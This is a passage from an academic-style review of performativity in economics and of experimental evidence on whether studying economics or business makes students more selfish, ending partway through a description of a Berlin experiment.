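Sociologists have approached the subject through the idea of performativity. The philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for utterances that do something instead of describing it, such as "I promise". Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie borrowed the word for the claim that economics helps make the economy it describes.

Their best-known example is a formula for pricing stock options, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A trader can look up most of what the formula requires, such as the current share price and the time left before the option expires. She has to estimate only the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to fluctuate. When the formula first appeared, actual option prices often differed widely from the prices it gave. Traders in Chicago then began to use printed sheets of prices calculated from the formula,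 and later software that included it. Market prices moved closer to the formula's predictions.

In MacKenzie's terms, the formula was performative in a generic sense as soon as traders used it, and in an effective sense once their use changed the market. Because the change brought prices closer to the formula, he also called it "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes. If using the formula had driven prices away from it, that would have been counterperformativity.

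Felin and Foss accepted that the Black-Scholes formula had changed option prices, but thought this was because it estimated the options' real value more accurately than its rivals did. Ferraro and colleagues replied that critics had attacked the formula's assumptions as unrealistic from the start, and that traders liked it partly because it left them only one quantity to discuss. They added that it predicted prices much less well after the stock market crash of October 1987.

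The crash does not settle the argument. If the formula had simply revealed the true value of options, it would be odd for prices to move away from it while traders still knew how to use it. Felin and Foss could answer that the crash was reality correcting an error in the formula, as they would expect. But the correction took years, and in the meantime an imperfect model had helped to set prices. Option prices are also unusually easy for a theory to change, because a trader can follow a price sheet without changing his character or his opinion of other people.

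Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objected that the sociologists had confused causing something with constituting it. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances constitutes a promise. Publishing a formula doesn't constitute setting a price, because people still have to learn the formula, trust it and trade with it. Francesco Guala had compared the authority of economics over people's behaviour with that of a priest who declares a couple married. Mäki replied that the priest's words create the marriage, whereas a lecturer who describes *homo economicus* can at most encourage students to imitate him. Researchers who study teaching therefore have to look for a causal effect, which they can expect to find in some students but not others.

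Ortmann argues in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* that Mäki read Austin too narrowly, because Austin also studied the effects of words on those who hear them. He suggests calling a scientific claim reflexively performative when spreading it affects what it describes in a way that bears on the claim's accuracy. The strength of this effect depends partly on how malleable the thing described is. Astronomers did not change Pluto by reclassifying it, but an economist can make a bank fail by calling it unstable. Felin and Foss and their opponents disagree mainly about how malleable human selfishness is.

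### A false theory can come closer to the truth

Lowe argues that neither reflexive prediction nor performativity fits the case that most interests the critics, in which learning economics makes people more selfish. He uses a simplified version of Marwell and Ames's public goods experiments, in which a theory predicts that people will contribute nothing. Participants who are told of this prediction give 20 per cent of their money on average, while the others give about 50 per cent. He assumes that hearing the prediction caused the difference.

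The theory was false before anyone heard it and is still false afterwards, so the prediction is not reflexive on the strict definition. Under Kopec's definition it would be an extremely weak case, even though contributions fell by more than half among participants who heard the prediction. The chance that every participant would give nothing was close to zero at the start and remains so, partly because half of them never heard the prediction.

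Lowe also doubts that there is a single prediction to examine. An economics course includes many models and theories, and some of their assumptions are deliberate simplifications that nobody claims are literally true. Anyone asking whether teaching made "the theory" true would have to pick out one of their statements, and the critics have never said which.

MacKenzie's Barnesian performativity avoids these problems because it requires only that economic life become more like economists' depictions of it. Lowe complains that performativity scholars do not explain what counts as a depiction or as being "more like" one. He also thinks the word has led philosophers into a less useful debate about whether economics has any independent reality to describe. Felin and Foss took up that debate in their rejoinder, *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds*, where they accused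 their opponents of ignoring human nature and the limits of what is possible. They asked how anyone could choose between theories if truth was not the test. Lowe's example suggests an answer, because whether people gave 20 or 50 per cent is a matter of fact, even if a theory helped to bring it about.

Lowe's own proposal uses the philosopher Helen Longino's idea of conformation, a general term for how well a description fits the world. Conformation comes in degrees, as one map can fit the ground better than another. On Lowe's account, science is self-fulfilling when people's use of it makes the world fit it better than it otherwise would have. In the example, contributions were 50 percentage points away from the prediction among people who had not heard it and 20 points away among those who had. The theory therefore went a long way towards fulfilling itself, but it did not become true.

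This definition suits the evidence on students better than the others, since hardly anyone expects a course to make people behave exactly like *homo economicus*. But it also makes self-fulfilment much easier to find. A fall in contributions from 50 to 49 per cent would count, and Lowe does not say how large a change must be to justify the term. He also does not say how to weigh a better fit in one respect against a worse fit in another. For instance, the self-interest model predicts that people will make low offers in the ultimatum game and accept them. If a course led students to make lower offers but reject more of the low offers they received, their behaviour would have moved towards the model as proposers and away from it as responders.

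Motives raise a similar difficulty. If the participants in Lowe's example gave less only because the prediction made them expect less from others, their behaviour would fit the self-interest model better, but their motives would not.

### Should teachers leave opportunism out?

Even if teaching people to expect opportunism makes some of them behave worse, not teaching it could leave others easier to cheat. Williamson gave roughly this defence in his 1996 reply to Ghoshal and Moran. As Felin and Foss summarise it, some people do harm others for their own gain, so firms need institutions to guard against them. If a buyer has never considered that a supplier might raise his price once she depends on him, she will not think to agree the price in advance.

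Williamson's defence includes the concession that only some people behave opportunistically, as he had already said in 1993. The critics can accept this and still object that safeguards meant for a few dishonest people affect everyone else. Suppose 10 employees in every 100 would each steal $1,000 a year, and a system of controls would stop them all. The firm saves $10,000. If the controls also annoy the other 90 so much that each does $120 less work a year, the firm loses $10,800, which is $800 more than it saves, and it would have been better off tolerating the theft. Before running costs, the controls are worth having only if the average loss is below about $111 per honest employee. A manager who has learned about opportunism will know to look for the employees who steal, but she also needs to know how the honest ones will react to the controls.

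The blog post *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* defends Williamson differently, saying that he used opportunism only as a tool for explaining contracts, not as a claim about human nature. That may have been his purpose, but a theory's effect on students depends on what they take from it.

Instructors can also teach much of Williamson's economics without the assumption. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016) point to a substantial body of management research that does without it, including a study of contracts at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some were short-term contracts for work that required specialised investments. Under Williamson's theory, such contracts are badly designed because either side could exploit the other's dependence. The study found no such opportunism, because the parties expected to learn from each other over the long term and belonged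 to a community of scientists. CERN is not a typical customer, so similar contracts might work badly for other organisations. But the example suggests that students should learn when safeguards are unnecessary as well as when they are needed.

Felin and Foss offered a broader defence of self-interest. They quoted the economist D. H. Robertson, who thought relying on it saves "that scarce resource Love" for where people need it most. They added that even perfectly altruistic people would need markets, because nobody knows enough to decide what everyone else should produce. The second point is a good argument for markets, but it weakens the case for teaching self-interest, because if altruists would need markets too, a lecturer can explain what markets are for without assuming that anyone is selfish.

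The replies to Ghoshal's 2005 essay were more sympathetic. Lex Donaldson, an organisation theorist, had criticised the economists' view of managers for years and helped to develop stewardship theory, which assumes that many managers want to do their jobs well. He agreed that the field needed more positive theories, but he did not accept that the scientific method was to blame for the bad ones. The distinction is reasonable, because researchers can test a theory of loyal managers as rigorously as a theory of disloyal ones. Donald Hambrick, a scholar of top executives, shared some of Ghoshal's concerns but doubted that academic theories were as harmful as he claimed. Executives in the 1980s and 1990s also faced hostile takeovers and pressure from large investors, which could have changed their behaviour whatever their professors had taught them.

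In his 2009 defence of agency theory, Joseph Heath conceded that people misuse the theory, for example by taking it to show that everyone is selfish or that shirking is only to be expected. He thought neither conclusion follows from it, and that the theory can help show how much a firm depends on its employees' honesty. The example of the owner and the manager supports him, since the honest but selfish manager cost half as much as the opportunist. A lecturer could use the same calculation to warn students that managers cheat or to show them how much a manager's honesty saves the owner.

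## Do economics and business students behave more selfishly than others?

Economics students usually behave noticeably more selfishly than other people in games played for money. There is less evidence about how they behave outside the laboratory, and some of it suggests the opposite. Most of these comparisons also cannot distinguish the effect of studying economics from any tendency of more selfish people to choose the subject.

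### Three games

The debate began with a comparison that Marwell and Ames made at the end of a project on a different question. Their paper, *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981), reports twelve experiments with the public goods game. In the basic version, 32 high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each received 225 tokens and believed they belonged to a group of 80. Students earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token they put in the common pot earned the group 2.2 cents, of which the contributor received about 0.03 cents. The students still contributed 42 per cent of their tokens. Contributions usually changed little when Marwell and Ames varied the group size, the payoffs or what players knew about one another.

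For their last experiment, Marwell and Ames recruited 32 first-semester economics graduate students at the University of Wisconsin, who gave 20 per cent of their tokens. The tokens were worth twice as much as before, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, since school students whose tokens were also doubled in value gave 47 per cent. Marwell and Ames had also asked a small panel of experts, nearly all economists, to predict what players would give. The average guess was about 20 per cent, which was too low for every group except the economics students.

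The two groups also differed in age and sex. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) pointed out in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* that the other players were school pupils and undergraduates, with equal numbers of each sex, whereas most economics graduate students were men. Men cooperated less than women in their own experiments, so part of the gap may have had nothing to do with economics. They worried less about age, because older students in their sample cooperated more, which should have made the graduate students look more generous. Gerlach (2017) reports in *The games economists play* that a 1985 attempt to replicate the original study failed. However, most of the later studies he cites, which used many different games, also found economics students to be more selfish.

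Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, used the ultimatum game with $10 at stake. According to *How Tempting is Corruption?* (Björn Frank and Schulze, 1998), economics students proposed to keep $6.15 on average and other students $5.44. As responders, economics students would accept an average minimum of $1.70, while the others wanted at least $2.44. Both groups were far from behaving like *homo economicus*. The way Carter and Irons assigned roles may have affected the result, because they made the students who did better at a word game the proposers. Robert Frank, Gilovich and Regan suspected that economics students, who learn that wages reflect productivity, might have felt they had earned a bigger share.

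Their own experiment was much larger, with 267 students each playing a prisoner's dilemma once with each of two partners. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the partner got nothing. The researchers added a random sum to every payment so that players could not work out what their partners had done. Economics majors defected in 60.4 per cent of their choices and other students in 38.8 per cent. Men were about 24 percentage points more likely to defect than otherwise similar women. The gap between economics majors and other students was about 17 points after adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game.

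Many of the players came from courses with the prisoner's dilemma on the syllabus, so some may have defected because they recognised the game, as Ylikoski suggests. This explanation is harder to apply to Marwell and Ames's result, because only two of their 32 graduate students could name the theory behind the experiment.

### Promises, envelopes and bribes

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, Frank and colleagues let players make non-binding promises to cooperate, and every player in the several conversations they recorded did so. The gap between economics majors and other students almost disappeared in this version, with economics majors defecting in 28.6 per cent of their choices and other students in 25.9 per cent. Where the rules did not allow promises, the figures were 71.8 and 47.3 per cent. Being able to promise therefore mattered more than the choice of degree, since economics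 majors who could promise defected less often than other students who could not.

Defecting after a promise is close to what Williamson meant by opportunism. On this evidence, economics students were more self-interested than others but hardly more opportunistic. Two other experiments tested honesty without a game between players, with opposite results.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, thought researchers should watch what students did when they did not know they were in an experiment. They left an envelope in each of 64 classrooms at George Washington University shortly before an advanced class. Half the classes were in economics and half were in subjects such as history, politics and psychology. Each envelope was unsealed, stamped and addressed, and contained ten $1 bills with a note saying that they repaid a loan. Eighteen of the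 32 envelopes left in economics classes came back with the money (56 per cent), compared with 10 of the 32 left in other classes (31 per cent).

Yezer and colleagues concluded that economics students were "substantially more cooperative" in real life than students of other subjects. The result counts against the view that economics students are generally dishonest, but it depends on a difference of eight envelopes and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Because the samples were small, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points. The researchers also did not know who had picked up each envelope. Students in the next class, usually in another subject, may have found some of them, although such mix-ups would tend to hide a difference between the groups. Frank and Schulze objected that the finders might have differed in sex or age.

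Their own experiment recorded both sex and subject. In 1997 they asked the audience at a student film club at the University of Hohenheim in Germany to imagine that the club had dropped a 200-mark note down a drain. Each person had to choose one of ten plumbers to retrieve it. The cheapest charged the club 20 marks and offered the chooser no bribe. Each of the others charged 20 marks more than the one before and offered a bribe 16 marks larger, so the most expensive charged the full 200 marks and offered a bribe of 144. After the film, the researchers drew one form at random and paid that person and the club accordingly.

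In this experiment, the club was the principal and the student was its agent. Of the 190 participants, 12 per cent chose the honest plumber and 28 per cent took the largest bribe. Among the 161 whom Frank and Schulze had enough information to compare, those who studied economics or a related subject took significantly larger bribes. Their estimates imply that roughly 40 per cent of this group took the largest bribe, compared with a little over 20 per cent of everyone else. Participants' payments did not depend on guessing what another player would do, and no one risked punishment.

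The bribery study shows more clearly who was dishonest, but the envelopes are a more natural test. A student at the cinema answered a hypothetical question about a plumber, with about one chance in 190 that the answer would cost the club anything, so taking 144 marks may have seemed more like a joke than a theft. The bribery question also looked like an economics exercise, with a price list and a payoff for each choice, whereas the envelope contained somebody's repayment to a friend. Economics students might well treat the bribery question as a maximisation problem and the envelope as a matter of ordinary decency. If so, both results could be right, though neither study tested this explanation.

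### What people say about their own honesty

Frey and Meier (2003) counted only two earlier studies of the question that went beyond laboratory experiments, one of which was the envelope study. Many researchers had simply asked people about their behaviour. Frank and colleagues wrote to 1,245 American professors in 23 disciplines and received usable answers from 576, including 75 economists. Of the economists, 9.3 per cent said they gave nothing to charity, against 1.1 to 4.2 per cent in the other groups of disciplines. That is seven economists, where the highest rate among the other groups would have produced three. The economists gave about 91 per cent as much as the researchers expected from their estimated incomes. They also reported volunteering slightly more than average and voting almost as often as the rest. A difference of four people is weak evidence that economists are less generous,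 especially when more than half the professors sent no usable reply.

The same researchers also questioned students at Cornell University at the start and end of a semester. They asked how likely the owner of a small business would be to report that a supplier had sent ten computers but billed for nine, how likely a stranger would be to return a lost envelope containing $100, and how likely the students themselves would be to do each of these things. Two of the three classes were introductory microeconomics, and the third was astronomy. One economics lecturer specialised in game theory and industrial organisation and emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, while the other was an expert on the economy of Maoist China and gave such material less emphasis. More students gave less honest or more cynical answers at the end of the semester in the game theorist's class than in the other economics class,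 and the astronomy students' answers shifted least.

This apparent response to the amount of economics taught has not held up well. Frank and colleagues reported no significance test for the differences. Yezer and colleagues repeated the survey in four classes of at least 125 students each: two in economics, one in biology and one in psychology. Six of the eight average answers in the economics classes became less cooperative, but only one of these changes was significant even at the 10 per cent level. One economics class became significantly more hopeful that a stranger would return the money.

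The two teams also disagreed about the original data. Frank and colleagues wrote that their two economics classes had begun with virtually the same average answers. Yezer and colleagues examined the unpublished figures and found that the game theorist's students had begun with considerably more cooperative answers. If so, their answers had more room to become less cooperative, and some of the decline may have been a return to what was normal at Cornell.

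Yezer and colleagues objected more generally that survey answers depend on candour as well as honesty. In their own survey, students put the chance that they would return $100 at 68 per cent on average, with little difference between subjects. In the envelope experiment, with only $10 at stake, economics classes returned 56 per cent of the envelopes and other classes 31 per cent. The economics students' survey answers were closer to the observed return rate, although the answers came from first-year students and the experiment involved more advanced ones. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had similarly guessed in 1994 that economists are no more selfish than other people but more accepting of how people behave.

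Students also put the chance that a stranger would return their $100 at 25 per cent. This was close to the actual rate in the non-economics classes, so a course that made them more cynical about strangers could have made them more accurate. Events outside the classroom can change answers too. Yezer and colleagues asked whether students would prefer fast American growth with even faster growth in Japan, or slower growth in both countries with America ahead. The share who preferred America ahead fell from 61 to 56 per cent over the semester in the four classes combined. The psychology and biology students had not been studying trade, but a television debate and a vote in Congress on the North American Free Trade Agreement had put trade in the news.

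Students may not answer questionnaires candidly, which is a good reason to distrust the results, but candour matters less in games with real money. A student who cooperates only to look decent still cooperates and gives up money to do so. The better objection to games is that they may not predict what people do elsewhere. An economics student who defects against a stranger for $3 may still behave well towards a colleague, and comparing students' choices in games cannot rule that out.

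### Do economics students care less, or expect less?

Even within the games, selfish choices can have different causes. Marwell and Ames asked their players what a fair contribution would be. More than three-quarters of the players who weren't economics students said about half or more. Over a third of the economics students refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify, and those who did answer were much more likely to say that contributing little or nothing was fair. The economics students were also about half as likely as the other players to say they had been concerned about fairness. They seemed either not to care about fairness or to mean something different by it.

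But a conditional cooperator might care about fairness and still keep her money because she expects others to keep theirs. Gerlach designed an experiment to separate these three explanations. His participants were 165 undergraduates at a British university, of whom 42 studied economics, 60 an arts subject and 63 a science. He chose a game that few of them were likely to know, which reduced the chance that economics students would recognise it from a lecture.

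The game has three players. A proposer gets £12 and decides how much to offer a receiver. A judge, who has £7, sees the offer and can either let it stand or pay £2 to divide the £12 differently. A self-interested judge never pays, so a self-interested proposer who expects such a judge offers nothing. Every student played all three roles. Before making an offer, they said how much they expected another proposer to offer them. They then explained their own offer in a few sentences, judged someone else's, and said what a fair offer would have been. Two graduate students in psychology, who did not know what subject each student studied, recorded which explanations mentioned fairness.

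| | Economics | Arts | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Mentioned fairness | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Offer they considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Offer they expected from others | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Overruled offers they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

Economics students had almost the same idea of a fair offer as everyone else, but they expected and offered much less. Gerlach estimated that their lower expectations accounted for about 53 per cent of the difference in offers. He found no significant difference in how often students mentioned fairness, but the gap between 48 and 67 per cent is not small, and with only 42 economics students he could easily have missed a real difference.

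Their expectations were too low for the group as a whole, whose average offer was about £4.28, but almost exactly right for other economics students, who offered £2.83. An economics student who dealt mainly with her classmates would find her pessimism confirmed, while one who dealt with students from across the university would find people more generous than she had expected. A self-fulfilling theory would produce this pattern, but so would pessimists choosing to study economics.

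Lower expectations do not explain everything. Gerlach read the judges' decisions as further evidence of scepticism, on the theory that people who doubt others follow a norm are less willing to pay to enforce it. But a judge can see the offer and doesn't need to guess what it will be. If she thinks it unfair and still won't spend £2 to correct it, she may value fairness at less than £2. Carter and Irons's economics students were likewise less willing to give up money by rejecting a low offer.

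Frank and colleagues had tried to remove the effect of expectations by asking students what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma if they knew their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58 per cent said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of 41 students from other subjects. Nearly everyone in both groups said they would defect if they knew their partner would. The answers were hypothetical, both groups were small, and the economics students may have been more candid. The bribery experiment avoided part of this problem by offering a chance of real money, and it also found a gap between economics students and others when expectations about other players made no difference. Pessimism about others therefore seems to explain much of economics students' selfishness in games, and weaker concern for others seems to explain some of the rest.

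Gerlach measured students' expectations before their offers so that they would not adjust their expectations to justify what they offered. He admitted that they could have decided on an offer as soon as they read the instructions and then assumed that others would do the same, in which case selfishness would cause the pessimism. Some proposers also made decent offers only to avoid being overruled, so the offers did not measure generosity alone.

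### How large and how consistent is the gap?

The gap varies a good deal between games. Economics students contributed 22 percentage points less of their money than the school students in Marwell and Ames's basic experiment. They tried to keep about 7 per cent more of the total in the ultimatum game, and offered about 16 per cent less of it in Gerlach's game. The gap also depends partly on the comparison group. *Are Economists Rational, or Just Different?*, which studied American and Canadian students, suggested that psychology students may be less selfish than both economics students and students of other subjects. An experiment with only psychology students for comparison could then make economics students look unusually selfish when they were not.

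Men are overrepresented in economics, which complicates the comparison, but the gap between economics students and others also differs by sex. Haucap and Müller (2014), in *Why are Economists so Different?*, ran a trust game with 577 economics and law students in Düsseldorf, about half of them women. Among the more advanced students, 23 per cent of the women in economics trusted their partner, compared with 80 per cent of the women in law. For men the figures were 44 and 58 per cent. In the bribery experiment the difference was larger among men, with male economists taking the largest bribes and men from other subjects the smallest. A correction that adds the same amount for every man, like the one Frank and colleagues used, would miss both patterns.

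Reviews of the literature find a difference in selfishness but disagree about how much it matters. *University Students, Economics Education, And Self-interest* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2023), a systematic review, concluded that economics students are more self-interested than others. Individual studies are less consistent. The thesis *Un estudio sobre el comportamiento auto-interesado en los estudiantes universitarios* (Miragaya Casillas, 2022) cites one that found no difference and another in which economics students were more altruistic.

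Hellmich (2019), in *Are People Trained in Economics “Different,” and if so, Why?*, was more cautious and called the existing evidence "mostly ambiguous". *Do economists act like the self-interested decision-makers from our models* (2025), a blog post, quotes his conclusion that people trained in economics tend to put their own interests first in games and other situations that resemble economic problems, partly because of what they expect from others. In most less obviously economic decisions, he concluded, they do not seem much less concerned about other people or more likely to expect opportunism. Hellmich thought that participants look for clues about what kind of situation they are in, and that self-interest may even be the norm in a market-like setting. That would help explain why the gap is clearest in the laboratory, but most of the research took place there, so there are few results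 from elsewhere for comparison.

The 2023 review also warned that most studies compare different students at a single time. This limitation applies to Frank and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment. In the versions without promises, economics majors in their first two years defected in 73.7 per cent of their choices, compared with 53.7 per cent for other students. In the last two years the figures were 70.0 and 40.2 per cent. The gap was therefore 20 points among the younger students and about 30 among the older ones, mainly because the older students outside economics defected less than the younger ones. Frank and colleagues took this as a sign that economics training had some effect. But the older and younger students were different people, and, as Gerlach points out about such comparisons, the less selfish economics students may have dropped out.

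## Does studying economics or business change the students who take it?

Several teams have followed the same students through their courses, which avoids much of the doubt about dropouts. Most found that students who chose economics or business were already somewhat less generous when they started, but the teams disagree about whether the teaching then made those students more selfish.

### Small donations in Zurich

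Students at the University of Zurich renewed their registration each semester on a form with two boxes. Ticking one gave 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a fund that made cheap loans to needy students, and ticking the other gave 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier obtained nearly 97,000 decisions made by 28,586 students over five semesters between 1998 and 2001. New students made their first decision before attending any lectures, so their university teachers cannot have influenced it.

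At that first decision, 68 per cent of economics students and 73 per cent of others gave to at least one fund. Economics here includes business, because Zurich students took the same courses for about two years before choosing between them. New students who had attended high schools that specialised in economics were about 4 percentage points less likely to give than similar students who had not. It was unclear whether those schools had changed their pupils or attracted less generous ones, but economics students still gave less often than others when Frey and Meier left this group out.

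The later figures are harder to interpret.

| Stage of study | Economics and business students who gave | Other students who gave |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 67% | 71% |
| Later years of the first degree | 56% | 70% |
| Doctorate | 61% | 61% |

The gap grows from 4 points to 14 and then disappears, but different people reach each stage. Many students fail the exam at the end of the first two years, and few of those who pass go on to a doctorate, so neither change is necessarily an effect of studying economics.

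Frey and Meier therefore concentrated on the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. They measured how each student's decisions changed over time, and compared the changes among economics students with those among students of other subjects. Extra semesters of economics had no statistically significant effect. Their estimate implies that eight more semesters of economics, instead of another subject, would reduce a 50 per cent chance of giving to about 45 per cent, with a margin of error from about 34 to 57 per cent. Frey and Meier concluded that economics education does not make people act more selfishly, but this is too strong, because the figures are compatible with a moderate effect as well as with none.

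The evidence on selection is clearer, and it mostly concerns business students. In their first two years in Zurich, 73 per cent of students who later chose economics gave to a fund, compared with 61 per cent of those who later chose business. Both groups took the same courses, so differences in teaching cannot explain the gap. Future economists were about as generous as students in other subjects. The business students were already less generous before they specialised, whereas Ghoshal blamed business schools for their graduates' conduct.

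Frey and Meier's results also depend heavily on the comparison group. In the later years of their degree, business students' giving fell by 7.5 points relative to that of arts students. Veterinary students' giving fell by 8 points. Veterinary courses are not thought to teach selfishness, so the cause may be that students in demanding subjects become busier or shorter of money. A researcher who compared business students only with arts students might have attributed the decline to economics, but would have found no relative decline by comparing them with veterinary students.

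Students may also refuse to give for reasons other than selfishness. In an anonymous survey by Frey and Meier, which 18 per cent of students answered, economics and business students were further to the right politically and thought less of the two funds, and students with these views were less likely to give. After controlling for these views, income and expectations about others, Frey and Meier found that economics students in their first two years were more likely to give than similar students in other subjects. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect doubts about the funds, although students who want to keep their 12 francs also have a motive to doubt the funds.

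### Taking economics on the side

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used similar records from the University of Washington, where students could donate each quarter to WashPIRG, a public interest campaign group, and to Affordable Tuition Now (ATN), which campaigned for lower fees. According to Yoram Bauman's blog, Stand-Up Economist, the researchers knew the major of each of the 8,743 students, when they had taken economics classes and whether they had donated.

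Economics majors were less likely than other students to donate, but studying more economics did not make them less likely to give. Students majoring in other subjects became less likely to donate after taking economics. In a *New York Times* article, Bauman and Rose suggested that these students might have suffered a "loss of innocence" after encountering certain ideas or certain economics teachers.

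In Washington, the susceptible students were those who had not chosen economics as their main subject. This is roughly the opposite of one worry about difference-in-differences studies, that people who choose economics may be unusually susceptible to its lessons. Perhaps the majors already thought like economists when they arrived and had little left to learn about self-interest from the lectures. They also gave less to begin with, so their giving had less room to fall. If either explanation is right, studies of economics majors alone will underestimate the effect on other students, including the many business students who take economics because their degree requires it.

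The result also depends on what the students thought of the two groups. Bauman and Rose argued that ATN benefited students in general, so someone who wanted lower fees but let others pay for the campaign was free riding. They were less sure about WashPIRG, whose aims went beyond the interests of students. They wrote that if a group campaigned for economy-wide price controls, an economics course might reduce donations "not because students become more selfish but because they become more educated". This explanation fits WashPIRG better than ATN, although critics on Bauman's blog thought ATN's policies were misguided too.

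Women in Zurich and Washington were less likely to donate than comparable men, but in Frank and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, women cooperated more than men. Ticking a box for a small donation and cooperating with a stranger evidently measure somewhat different things, so an effect on one need not appear in the other.

### One semester or a whole degree

Two studies published in the *Southern Economic Journal*, in 2024 and 2025, reached opposite conclusions. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes the first, which Girardi ran with Sai Madhurika Mamunuru, Simon Halliday and Samuel Bowles at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They recruited 207 of the 295 students in four intermediate microeconomics courses and one large nutrition course. Each student played games for real money at the start and end of the semester, and could earn more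 by correctly guessing what others would do.

The games were the dictator game and a trust game. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, an early presentation of the results, give the equation they used to estimate the effect:

*y* = *α* + *γ* × Post + *β* × Econ × Post + *u*

Here *y* is a student's result, such as the amount she gives away, and *α* is her starting level. Post is 0 in the first survey and 1 in the second. Econ is 1 for economics students and 0 for nutrition students. *γ* is the change among the nutrition students, *β* is the extra change among the economics students, and *u* is everything else that affects the result. In the invented example of economics and history students, *γ* would be −$1 and *β* would be −$2.

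The economics students in Amherst started out slightly less generous than the nutrition students. Over the semester the two groups changed by similar amounts, so *β* was not distinguishable from zero. The same was true of expectations, so the courses do not seem to have made students more pessimistic about other people either.

Some of the students followed a conventional syllabus and others a "post-Walrasian" one, which departs from the model of perfect markets associated with Léon Walras. Girardi and colleagues found that both had little or no effect on selfishness. Girardi suggests that a single course may not influence students deeply, or that students understand economics is about more than selfishness. Adam Smith and other eighteenth-century writers thought that markets encourage honesty, and a course that explains how strangers come to trade peacefully might offset some of the influence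 of *homo economicus*.

In *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 students from three successive intakes of a bachelor's programme in business and economics. Relative to comparable students, they came to place less value on helping others. Younger students changed more than older ones, and the effect varied among majors such as accounting, finance and economics. An earlier version of the study, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2022), reported no such decline among students in other disciplines.

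| | Amherst study | Sundemo and Löfgren's study |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 207, including the comparison group | More than 900 in business and economics |
| Teaching | Intermediate microeconomics | Bachelor's programme in business and economics |
| Comparison group | Students in a nutrition course | Comparable students in other subjects |
| Duration | One semester | Several years |
| Main measure | Choices and predictions for money | Prosocial values |
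| Result | No discernible effect | Decline in prosocial values |

### Why the two studies might disagree

The difference in duration could explain much of the disagreement, especially because the Amherst study was small. Its early version had 202 students, only 46 of them taking nutrition. The presentation includes a precise margin of error only for a question about immigration. Economics students' opposition to a statement favouring tight restrictions fell by 0.33 standard deviations relative to that of the nutrition students, with a standard error of 0.13. (A standard deviation measures how widely the students' answers vary.) Even this result was only marginally significant after Girardi and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions they had tested.

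An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. If the estimates from the games were about as precise as the one from the immigration question, the Amherst study could reliably have detected only an effect well above 0.25 standard deviations. If a degree lowered generosity by 0.3 standard deviations, spread evenly over six semesters, one semester would lower it by 0.05, which a study of this size would almost certainly miss. The Zurich records cover a much longer period, but their margin of error is also too wide to rule out a slow decline.

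Students normally take an introductory course before intermediate microeconomics, and that course may already have changed them by the time of the first survey. The researchers would then have counted the change as selection. Sundemo and Löfgren's finding about younger students makes this more plausible, because it suggests that any change may come early in a degree.

On the other hand, the difference in subjects makes it harder to attribute Sundemo and Löfgren's result to the self-interest model. Girardi describes intermediate microeconomics as the course that exposes undergraduates to that model most intensively. If the model were mainly responsible, a semester of microeconomics should have a larger effect than a typical semester of a business degree, which also includes subjects such as accounting and marketing. Business students also apply for internships, meet recruiters and compare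 salaries. The variation among majors is also hard to explain by the economics they all studied alone.

The two studies also measured different things. Sundemo and Löfgren measured values with a questionnaire, and found that students with more prosocial attitudes gave more to charity in a dictator game with real money. This is useful evidence that the questionnaire measures something real. But a correlation between students does not show that a student whose answers change will also give differently, since she may only have learned to talk differently, as Jensen suggested.

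The choice of comparison group is a less likely explanation. The nutrition students in Amherst could have hidden an effect only by becoming less generous for reasons that did not affect the economics students. If their course had made them more caring, economics would have looked worse. Sundemo and Löfgren's comparison group raises the opposite concern, that other students might have changed in the same way if they had faced the same workload and career prospects. The veterinary students in Zurich are a reason to take this possibility seriously, although the lack of any decline in other disciplines counts against it.

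The studies are compatible with a small, gradual change in values that one semester is too short to reveal. But they contradict the idea that a single course on *homo economicus* makes most students markedly more selfish, because even the Amherst study was large enough to detect such a change.

### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

Following students over time does not remove selection entirely, since people who choose economics might have changed differently from other students whatever they studied. An admissions rule can help. Suppose a university admits students to economics if they score at least 600 in an entrance exam. An applicant with 601 points and another with 599 are likely to be very similar, but only the first gets in. If, across many such pairs, the admitted applicants later behave differently from the rejected ones, the degree is probably responsible.

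Chen and colleagues (2021) used cut-offs in the Chinese college admission system in this way. *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) reports that they found no difference between economics students and others in the trust, dictator and ultimatum games. This is important evidence against a teaching effect because it concerns a whole degree rather than a single course, and because the students had to make choices rather than describe their values. However, such comparisons apply only to students near the cut-off, and usually only to those who wanted a place. They therefore provide little evidence about the students in Washington who took economics alongside their main subject and whose giving did fall.

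### The start and end of a degree in Berlin

An experiment in Berlin led Petersen and colleagues to a different conclusion. They compared 114 business students with 104 social work students. About half of each group took part in the first week of their first term, and the rest were in their final term, after at least two and a half years of study.

In a standard dictator game, each student divided €10 with a stranger. In a second version, the student started with €7 and the stranger with €3, and the student could give money to the stranger or take some from them. The other four decisions involved three people. The first person had €15 and passed €5, €8, €10 or €12 to the student, who then decided how much to give the third person. A self-interested student would take or keep as much as possible each time.

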